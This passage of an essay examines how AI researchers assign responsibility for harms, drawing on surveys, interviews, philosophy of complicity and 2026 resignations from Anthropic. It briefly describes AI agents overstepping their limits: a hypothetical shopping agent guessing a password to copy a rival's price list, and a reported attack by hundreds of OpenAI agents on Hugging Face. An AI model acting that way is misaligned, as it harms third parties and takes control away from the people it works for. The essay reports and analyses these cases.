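Where researchers draw the line depends partly on their jobs, but experience at work can also move it. In 2018 and 2019, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed five executives and 64 people who were creating AI systems for *Bright and Dark Imagining*. None of their organisations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of AI, so the creators had to work out the moral questions for themselves, and what they did depended largely on what had surprised them.

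One interviewee had built a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target. He was delighted to find that it also sorted the drugs into groups without being instructed to. Such surprises during technical work encouraged what Hagtvedt and colleagues call bright imagining, in which creators pictured a promising future and developed their ideas freely. They treated moral issues as a matter for general safeguards that applied across projects.

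Creators were also surprised when they looked beyond the technical work to users or the wider social setting. These surprises led to dark imagining, in which creators pictured the harm their own idea could do. One feared that people could use her AI to find someone who had just posted about a break-up and send him videos blaming women. Creators who imagined such harms tended to take responsibility themselves and build limits into the design. About half of the sample mainly imagined bright futures and about 30% mainly dark ones, although many did both.

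Technical surprises happened all the time, while social ones were rare. If Hagtvedt and colleagues are right, ordinary work on capabilities gives people many reasons for excitement and few for concern, even if nobody intends this. A researcher who never meets a user would have even fewer reasons for concern. But the order of events comes from the creators' recollections. People who already worry about harm may pay more attention to users and remember more unpleasant surprises. If so, the surprises would explain less than they seem to.

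### What surveys add

The largest survey suggests that researchers are quite willing to accept responsibility. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people in June and July 2024 who had recently published AI papers. Two thirds thought that "the people who create AI systems" should be "held responsible" for what those systems do. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to leave responsibility for its effects to the users.

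The statement that two thirds of respondents agreed with is ambiguous. "Held responsible" could mean that creators should pay damages, accept blame or explain themselves, meanings that Hart would have wanted to separate. Since 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, many of them may have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies. The German researchers could therefore have agreed with the statement without contradicting what they said in their focus groups.

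O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Nearly a quarter of the 3,718 answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan's team sees some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for their research and the rest of society answers for what people do with it. Other respondents worried about the technology itself or the people behind it, for instance about profit motives and the concentration of power, so the division is far from universal.

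Karanam, the primary coder of these answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Someone who writes "misuse" without saying who would do it, or how, shifts responsibility to users of the technology without identifying any in particular.

*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Researchers also wanted the public involved at later stages rather than earlier ones. So even researchers who want creators to be responsible for the effects of AI may not want outsiders to have a say in what they create.

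Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can do most tasks at least as well as people, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Overall, though, more respondents opposed that pace than supported it (about 40% to 29%), according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

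All of these figures come from 4,260 people, about 4% of those who received an invitation. The official response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The survey was only in English and took place before companies released the first reasoning models.

Researchers are more willing to accept limits on research itself when a survey names a particular danger. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, such as logistics algorithms. The use of a weapon is obvious from the start, so it is harder to argue that someone else will decide it later. A strong majority also wanted machine learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

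AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly, according to the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. An academic may therefore think companies are responsible for AI's effects without expecting them to act responsibly.

### Why surveys disagree about catastrophe

Surveys give very different impressions of how seriously researchers take existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly irreversible. Only 3% of the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question named it as the main worry, and Karanam presents this as a corrective to media hype. But an earlier survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or to leave it powerless in a similarly lasting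 and serious way. Everyone who answered that question had to consider the possibility, including people who would never have raised it.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated its respondents as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that asking them for a probability reveals little about how uncertain they are or how else they might think about risk. Katja Grace, first author on the AI Impacts survey, has published a reply about its methods. The objection has some merit, since people can give a number without having thought much about the subject. But asking for a single greatest worry is also limited, because it measures priorities rather than beliefs about what is likely.

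Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with fake videos. If someone asks her for the probability of extinction, her answer will add to the evidence that researchers see a serious risk of it. If someone asks what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation" and be counted among the 97%. Both answers are honest, but a reader who saw only one could not infer the other.

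The 3% also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) into separate categories. Adding these to existential risk would give at most 12%. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen would probably count under malicious use. Karanam herself says the 3% figure is incomplete.

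For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. On average, the experts who rated "dangerous capabilities" gave them a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

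When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, only 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth as a concern. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone chose three concerns. Even so, a risk can rank low as a concern even when experts consider it very dangerous.

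In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, a third of researchers said that AI's benefits and risks were about equal, which could mean that both are small or that both are enormous. Another survey they describe, by Bao and colleagues, distinguished between these views and found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

### Which actors experts would hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to rate, from one to five, how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of four or five for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got two or three. One expert said it was impossible to overstate "how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are".

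This is almost the opposite of what Widder and Nafus's engineers thought, but the two groups were considering different things. The panel rated seven types of actor, such as developers, deployers and users, but not individual researchers. A researcher at a frontier lab could agree that her company is primarily responsible and still believe that its executives should bear that responsibility. Many panel members were also policy or governance specialists, so they were judging other people's responsibility more than their own.

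The panel's high rating for governments gives some support to researchers who want to leave consequences to policymakers, but the panel did not expect less of developers because of it. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may take it, and that competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker regulation.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they acknowledge that their ratings do not measure these separately. A company could get a five because it creates a danger or because it has the best engineers to fix it, and only the first reason suggests that the company has done something wrong. Saeri and colleagues also think that the remaining disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, so more data would not resolve them.

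### Newer interviews

All of these answers predate the AI incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind. Two sets of interviews published in 2026 also predate the incidents, but they suggest that the usual distinctions between building capabilities and answering for consequences are becoming harder to make.

For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest in AI, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that people use frames, or shared ways of interpreting a subject, to cope with several difficulties, including deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. People disagree about whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a mind, and about whether experts design its abilities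 or they emerge from large-scale training.

These frames could easily affect where someone draws the line. If AI is a tool, it seems natural to blame the user. If its abilities emerge from training, a developer can say that nobody designed the harmful ones, but she could equally conclude that nobody should release a system before finding out what it can do. Anthis and colleagues were building a theory, not testing one, so it remains unclear how often professionals reason either way.

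*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports the other interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Because the interviews were about that subject, the figure is a poor guide to how they rank it against other risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier labs that automation would lead to explosive growth.

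Still, the danger these 20 people named comes from capability research itself, unlike the misuse that worried many of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A lab that builds such a system and keeps it will also be its deployer and user, so its researchers will not be able to pass responsibility to a customer.

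## Two arguments for placing responsibility elsewhere: neutral tools and unforeseeable effects

When outsiders use an AI system or method and it causes harm, its developers can argue that the technology was neutral and somebody else misused it. They can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what would happen. Either argument can be a good defence, depending on what the developers built and when they could still have changed it.

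### Neutral tools

The neutrality argument has three premises:

1. A general method has good uses and bad uses.
2. The user chooses between them.
3. Whoever chooses a use is the only person who answers for it.

The user therefore answers for any harm, and the developer does not.

One AI professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2021 called AI a "collection of methods" that the Chinese government could use to track dissidents and other people could use to monitor whales. He saw no moral component in it. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO (You Only Look Once), a fast and popular program that finds and labels objects in images, publicly disowned a similar belief in 2020. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he felt somewhat humiliated that he had ever believed science had nothing to do with politics and research was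 always good, whatever its subject.

The moderator of *Debating Technology*, a 2025 World Economic Forum panel at Davos, had covered Silicon Valley for 25 years and called it "inherently true" that technology has good and bad uses. But the moderator had also heard people, especially the makers of technology, make this point in a way that neglects the "responsibility to push and steer and limit the technology".

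A tool can have two uses without being neutral between them. A flick knife can slice bread, but its designer clearly meant it as a weapon. AI developers make similar choices when they select training data and decide which tasks a model should do well. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives an example in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. If white prisoners have historically received parole and black prisoners have not, a model trained on those decisions will recommend the same. A parole board that trusts the model would then discriminate without choosing to. Hinton also thinks this bias is easier to measure in a model than in people, because a developer can freeze the model and test it. If so, the developer is well placed to find the bias before it harms any prisoner.

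The third premise is wrong because two people can answer for the same harm. If a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, and the shopkeeper sells him petrol anyway, the shopkeeper is guilty too, but the arsonist is no less guilty. But the example also supports the developer's case, because knowing that somebody will misuse a product is not enough to make selling it wrong. Every petrol seller knows that some arsonist will buy petrol, and we don't blame them all for arson.

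This defence is weaker when nobody can stop a foreseeable misuse later. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and train it further, including to ignore its safeguards. Hinton called releasing the weights of large models "crazy", because it would make it much easier for one person to cause chaos, for example with an engineered virus. As with any published method, a company cannot take weights back once strangers have downloaded them, so it has to think about misuse before it publishes them.

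Publishing weights may still be the right decision, for instance because conservation groups can rarely afford to train a large model. But a developer who defends a release this way is weighing good uses against bad ones, which the neutrality argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### General methods and informed users

Defenders of neutrality have two better replies. The first is that general methods differ from systems with a particular purpose. Another of Anthis and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that a government asked to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He blocked the project and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea. He knew what the system would decide and whose education it would affect. Someone who maintains a general-purpose statistics library knows neither, so it would be odd to expect the same of her.

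The other reply is that the people who deploy a system often understand the setting better. A hospital knows its patients, its staff and its busy nights, while the model's developer may never have visited. This is a good reason to give the hospital a large share of the responsibility, but developers know things that hospitals don't. One interviewee thought that only developers who understood how data entered a system could remove its bias. A developer who wants the hospital to decide therefore owes it an honest account of where the model fails, and can hardly blame it for a bad choice if she withheld bad test results.

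### When no user chose the act

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, weaken the second premise. The user of an image-recognition program decides which pictures to search and what to do with the results, but the user of an agent gives it a goal and the agent works out the steps. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier, and the agent guesses a password and copies a rival's private price list. The owner did not choose the break-in and may never find out about it. In several incidents in 2026, agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for.

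An interviewee who had served on an AI ethics committee thought the blame always lay with "the person who gave the order", never with the AI. That is reasonable if the order was to break in. Here the order was harmless, although the owner might have been careless in giving the agent more access than it needed. Much of the remaining responsibility falls on the people who trained the agent, set its limits and decided it was ready for customers.

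Those people might answer that they had no idea it would guess a password. But a developer can't easily use both this defence and the neutral-tool defence for the same break-in, because a neutral tool does what its user directs, whereas an unforeseeable act is one that nobody directed or expected.

### Unforeseeable effects

The argument from unforeseeability is shorter:

1. People answer only for effects that they knew about or could have known about.
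2. Researchers who develop a new method cannot know what effects it will have.

Researchers therefore do not answer for those effects.

The first premise is reasonable and fits Douglas's standard of negligence, under which people are judged by what a careful person in the same position would have noticed. But "cannot know" in the second premise is ambiguous. It may mean that researchers can't predict the effects in detail, which is nearly always true, or that they have no reason to look for harmful effects at all, which is true much less often. The argument needs the second meaning but usually seems plausible because of the first.

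Hinton used a version of the unforeseeable-effects argument in December 2025, when an interviewer asked whether he felt responsible for putting humanity in danger. "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty," he replied (quoted in Sun, 2025, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*). He said he would do the same again with the same knowledge, and he reserved guilt for people who know at the time that they are doing wrong.

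This is a good answer to a charge of recklessness, which requires knowing about the risk, but not to a charge of negligence. Hinton had also expected AI to do great things for productivity, health care and education, so he could foresee its good effects in outline.

In the Nobel interview a year earlier, Hinton said he wished he had worried sooner about machines becoming more intelligent than people, but he had thought this was far off and could wait. He also mentioned that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had raised the problem in the early 1950s, in about one sentence. The idea was therefore available to Hinton, but it doesn't follow that he should have acted on it. For much of his career, almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and researchers who can't get a program to work have little reason to plan for it taking control. The excuse that he couldn't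 foresee the danger is very good for the early decades and gets weaker as the systems improve.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people so often notice harmful effects too late. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

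The dilemma supports researchers who say that early prediction is hard, but it gives them no reason to wait for certainty. If waiting reduces their control, it makes sense to take simple precautions early and avoid steps they can't reverse. A researcher might test a method on a small scale, or let a few outsiders use it before everybody does. Her responsibility also changes as she learns more. She may have been excused for not foreseeing a harm when she started the project, but that excuse no longer holds two years later, after the first reports of harm.

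Releasing a model's weights makes the dilemma worse. Collingridge had in mind control that is lost gradually as society comes to rely on a technology, but a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control at once, possibly before anyone has used the model. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet can study how customers use it while it can still change the model. But this gives one company more power over the technology, which some researchers also fear.

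### Redmon leaves computer vision

Redmon had good reason to think about harm well before he stopped. Redmon and Farhadi ended *YOLOv3* (2018), a jokey technical report on the third version of the program, by asking what people are going to do with object detectors. They expected technology companies to use them to harvest personal data, and pointed out that the military was also funding much of the research. They hoped that most users were doing harmless things such as counting zebras in a national park, but wrote that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". In a footnote, they disclosed that the Office of Naval Research and Google were funding the work.

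Redmon voiced concern in 2018. On February 20, 2020, he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research, which counts as taking responsibility. He wrote that he had seen his work's impact and that the military uses and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He didn't say there which uses he had seen, so it's hard to know how much of his decision came from what he learned after 2018 and how much from changing his mind about what he already knew.

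Redmon made the announcement during an argument on Twitter. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just told authors to discuss the broader impact of their papers. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that researchers should withhold because of its impact, and Redmon offered his own experience. Grosse argued that predicting social effects is hard and takes expertise, so specialists should do it instead of a paper's authors. Redmon thought "it's hard and other people can do it for us" was a really bad argument.

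Grosse is right that an expert in image recognition may know little about policing or war. But specialists can't assess a method they haven't heard of, and some effects take no special expertise to predict. Redmon could tell without a political scientist's help that armed forces might be interested in his program, because the US Navy's research office was funding him.

Accounts differ on how much of the field Redmon was condemning. Synced reports that he thought facial recognition had more downside than upside. *Code No Evil* attributes a harsher judgement to him, "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", and applies it to computer vision as a whole. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since facial recognition is much more closely tied to surveillance than general-purpose vision programs, which can also be used for tasks such as counting zebras.

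By the time Redmon left, he had little control over YOLO, so his decision could only affect what he himself did next. He had put the code online, where anyone could copy it, and by June 2020 other developers had released a new version, as the newsletter Import AI (2020) reported.

Some of Redmon's critics thought he should have moved to a safer area such as medical imaging. He later did something similar, working with Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) on *OlmoEarth*, a family of models that analyse satellite images. The paper was accepted for CVPR 2026, according to co-author Yawen Zhang's website, ten years after Redmon presented YOLO at the same conference. The team at the Allen Institute for AI built the models for environmental and humanitarian groups, which use them for work such as mapping mangrove forests. It published the weights under a licence that restricts military, defence-related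 and extractive uses.

People who thought their models were neutral would have no reason to write such a licence. It is less clear how much the licence can achieve, because it works best on people who were already going to obey it. Herzog and colleagues tested the models on tasks that included detecting ships and identifying their type, both of which would be useful to a navy.

### A drug-discovery team looks for misuse

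Redmon saw the danger years before he acted, but the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, had not thought about misuse at all until the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited them to speak about how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. To prepare, the team tried its own software and found within hours that it could also propose extremely harmful compounds, though nobody made any of them.

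Urbina and colleagues, who had spent decades using computers to improve human health, described the exercise in a 2022 paper. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They added that people in their field were "not trained to consider" misuse and that machine learning research did not require them to.

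There is no reason to doubt the team, but their experience counts against the unforeseeability argument. People who worked on arms control had already thought of the danger, and the team confirmed it almost as soon as somebody asked. A careful company could have made such a quick check earlier. But a scientist who never hears about a danger in training or from funders or journals is less to blame for missing it than one who ignored a warning. Much of the responsibility here belongs to the institutions that could have raised the question and didn't.

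Once they knew, the scientists took responsibility by publishing a warning, although doing so carried some risk of giving ideas to people who would misuse them. They also proposed better ethics training, a hotline for reporting dangerous work, and online access to models, with code and data available only on request so that developers would keep some control after publication. The paper also made it harder for anyone else, such as a drug-discovery company building similar software today, to claim that nobody had foreseen the misuse.

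### Responsibility by degrees

Both arguments hold in a modest form. Developers are less responsible when their work is general and when users understand the consequences better than the developers do and can prevent them. Nobody is to blame for an effect that a reasonable check at the time would have missed. A researcher's degree of responsibility therefore depends on how much control she has over what happens, what she knows or could find out, and how specific her work is to a harmful use.

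We should ask what a company could have done before it gave up control of a model. If we counted only the control it has on the day of the harm, it could reduce its responsibility by publishing the model's weights. What the company knew has to include what a sensible test would have revealed, or companies would do better not to test. No formula combines these factors, and people will weigh them differently.

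A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, is an easy case. Almost every kind of model needs one. Herzog and colleagues trained their satellite models with an optimiser called AdamW, and somebody else could use it to train a system that tracks dissidents. AdamW's inventors could not prevent the second use without preventing the first, and could foresee little except that people would train models with it. They are responsible for describing it honestly and for little else. That might change if an optimiser made training so cheap that almost anyone could build a dangerous model, because its inventor would then have a reason to warn people before publishing.

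Someone who assembles a dataset of labelled faces to train recognition systems has a much weaker claim to neutrality. The dataset is good for little except recognising faces, and surveillance is an obvious use of face recognition. She decides whose photographs to include, whether to ask those people first and who may have a copy. She loses most of her control once strangers download it. If she makes it freely available online and a government uses it to identify protesters, she bears some responsibility, though the government bears more. If she shares it only with laboratories that have agreed to limits, and one of them breaks the agreement, she bears much less.

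An autonomous agent can be as general as an optimiser, but a company that runs one on its own servers has far more control. It can restrict what the agent does, watch for trouble and shut it down. After the incidents of 2026, it also has good reason to check whether its agent will break into other people's systems. If the agent does so while looking for a cheaper supplier for a shop owner, the company bears most of the responsibility. The owner bears some only if he gave the agent access he should have known was unsafe. If a criminal orders the break-in, the criminal is mainly to blame, but the company still has to explain why its agent carried out the order.

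## The argument that someone else would build it

After the incidents of 2026, a researcher who trains agents at a frontier lab can't easily claim ignorance, and she can't blame the user for a break-in that no user ordered. She can still make the replaceability argument, that her own contribution makes no difference because somebody else would build the next model if she didn't.

People use this argument in two forms. In the excuse form, the researcher says her leaving would change nothing, so nobody should blame her for staying. In the active form, she says careful people ought to build the technology first, because less careful rivals will build it otherwise. The two forms don't fit together well, because the excuse assumes her replacement would do much the same as she does, while the active form assumes the replacement would do worse.

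### Hinton's excuse

In May 2023, just after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, but Metz reported that he had stopped giving that answer.

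Hinton called this argument an excuse, so he seems to have known it was weak. It is also less true of him than of most people in AI. Other researchers did discover versions of backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, and fast, cheap chips would probably have drawn people to neural networks eventually. But for much of Hinton's career hardly anyone believed in neural networks, so few others were available to do his work. Without him, the same systems might have arrived years later. Capability researchers today work in a crowded field, so they can more plausibly claim that someone else would do their work.

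Hinton said in 2025 that he didn't feel guilty, on the grounds that he hadn't known about the risks. Anyone who joined a frontier lab recently has heard about them, so they need the replaceability argument more than he does.

### When leaving lowers the risk

The argument depends on whether the lab would replace a researcher who leaves, how long that would take, and how careful the replacement would be. In a made-up example, a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a researcher stays. If she leaves, the lab may take a month to replace her. Each month of delay gives safety researchers time to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, but the new person may be less careful, which would raise it again. If the lab can't replace her, the project takes five months longer and the risk falls by one percentage point.

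Call the probability of replacement *r*, and call the risk that the new person's carelessness adds *c*, in percentage points. Her leaving then changes the risk by *r* × (*c* − 0.2) − (1 − *r*) × 1 points. Three sets of invented values give quite different advice:

| Chance of replacement | Risk added by a less careful replacement | Risk of catastrophe if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 points | 9.81% |
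| 90% | 0.5 points | 10.17% |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 9.65% |

If a researcher's replacement would be almost as careful as she is, leaving helps a little. If the replacement would be much less careful, she should stay, unless she is so hard to replace that the delay caused by her leaving outweighs the added risk. When the chance of replacement is 90%, leaving and staying are equally risky if the replacement adds about 0.31 points of risk.

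The excuse form is almost never exactly true. Even if the lab is certain to replace her with someone equally careful, the month it spends hiring lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 16 million lives on average. Where the replacement comes from also matters. If he leaves a rival lab, the rival slows down slightly, and if he leaves a safety team, the loss is greater than the example allows for.

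The value of a month's delay is also debatable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it has increased since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI behave as intended. If he is right, a researcher who is hard to replace has a stronger reason to leave now than she had in 2023, provided that other labs don't use the delay to overtake hers.

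### Five labs that trust themselves

Suppose five labs are racing, each is equally likely to finish first, and the winner's system determines the risk for everybody. If all five go slowly, the risk is 4%. Each lab believes that a system it built in a hurry would carry a 12% risk, and that a rival's would carry 15%. If a lab slows down alone, a rival wins, so the lab expects a 15% risk. If it keeps racing, it has a one in five chance of winning and expects a 14.4% risk, so by its own figures it should race.

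All five labs do the same calculation and race, although each would much prefer the 4% risk. Each thinks it is the most careful, and at least four of them are wrong. If they are equally careful, and any of them would produce a 12% risk, then one lab slowing down alone would not have raised the risk. The case for racing depended entirely on each lab's belief that it was more careful than the others.

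The calculation also leaves out the chance that other labs would follow. If a lab had more than about a 5.5% chance of getting the other four to slow down with it, slowing down would lower the risk even by the lab's own flattering figures. A lab that says it has to race is therefore also claiming that it has little influence over the others.

When one researcher leaves, her lab can hire the next best applicant, but if fifty leave in the same month, it may run out of good applicants. Whether she is replaceable therefore depends partly on what her colleagues do, and each of them may be staying because the others are.

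### Whether making no difference is a defence

Philosophers argued about such cases long before frontier AI labs existed. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to a man without his scruples who will push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, seems bound to tell George to take it. Williams thought this left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

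Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their results. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, in a village of a hundred people. The following week the bandits feel uneasy, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he made no difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has to count his fraction of the harm, even though nobody could perceive it.

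This is a good answer to a researcher who says her improvement to a model was too small to matter, but not to one who says a colleague would have made the same improvement. If another bandit would have replaced one who refused, the same number of beans would have been stolen. Glover accepted that results sometimes favour taking part, but thought people who argue this way tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set to others.

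Derek Parfit dealt with replacement more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit explains that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one on its own. The same could be true of the five labs. None of them can lower the risk much by itself, but together they raise it from 4% to 12%.

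Parfit did think replaceability sometimes matters, however. In another of his examples, four people on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If a fifth person will take your place on the platform, Parfit thinks you should save the ten. That seems right, and it is awkward for anyone using the excuse form, because if a researcher is easy to replace, the lab loses little when she leaves, so she should look for somewhere she would matter more.

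Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people who intentionally join a shared project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each person makes. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's absence would hardly have mattered. On this view, a researcher who helps a lab race towards a dangerous system is accountable for the race, even if many others wanted her job.

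But complicity can be the better choice. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), discuss the aid workers who fed Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994. Many of the killers lived in the same camps and took a share of the supplies. Some aid organisations left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin think a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to carry on, if enough depends on it. A researcher could defend staying at a lab in this way, but she would have to show what good she does there and could no longer rely on the claim that her staying makes no difference.

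The active form is this kind of defence. People who use it say that building dangerous AI is justified because the alternative is worse, much as Douglas thought that speeding through a city was justified if an injured person was in the car. The comparison is flawed because the driver did not cause the passenger's injury, whereas every lab that races adds to the emergency that the other labs cite.

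### Coxon leaves, Hubinger and Marks stay

People at the labs argued about this in public in September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that late on the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on social media and called on other staff to rethink their work. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which is capability research in its purest form. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but CTech quotes him as writing that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon had stopped believing this active form of the argument by the time he described it.

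Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. By the definition used here, he took responsibility, since he stopped the work and gave up the shares to do so. The loss also makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so that stake doesn't explain what he said.

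He was less damning in the interview than in the post. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the lab about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he was right, the staff are overestimating how careless their rivals are, and in the invented example that estimate contributes most to the case for staying.

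It is hard to say whether Coxon's departure lowered the risk. A pretraining researcher four months into the job is probably not hard to replace. But his post had more than 115 million views within about a day, by Mills's count, and the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown within the week. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the post and these calls as contributing to a surge of public attention to AI risk. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown gives other reasons, though, so Coxon's influence on it remains unclear.

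Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people intend, and superintelligence means AI much more capable than any person. Hubinger later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

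In his reply, Hubinger told the public something specific and embarrassing about his own employer while it was preparing to sell shares to investors. That comes close to disclosure, which would count as taking responsibility. He wrote "we" and, in the quoted reply, didn't blame competitors for the missing plan. He also didn't explain there why a company with no plan and an estimate above 10% should carry on.

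Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, did try to explain why developers continue. Writing in a personal capacity, he gave two reasons: commercial incentives, and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers who will abuse the technology or build it less safely. To his credit, he put commercial incentives first, while most people who use the active form leave them out. He attributed both reasons to "AI developers" without saying how far he shared them. He accepted a narrower task for himself, safety research, which he does because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

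Marks's position is easier to defend than that of a capability researcher at the same company. If he left, the lab might become somewhat less careful but slow down very little. But safety work can also make a model ready to sell sooner, which adds to the pace that Marks says he and many of his colleagues "desperately want" to slow.

### Benton's way out

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on September 11 (Benton, 2026). He describes his former colleagues as trapped. Either they stop and "less conscientious people take their place", or they continue and may take part in enormous harm.

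Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company, including his old employer, to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had suffered nothing as severe, which Benton attributed partly to luck. If he is right, the two companies differ less in how careful they are than their records suggest, which weakens the case for making sure the more careful one wins.

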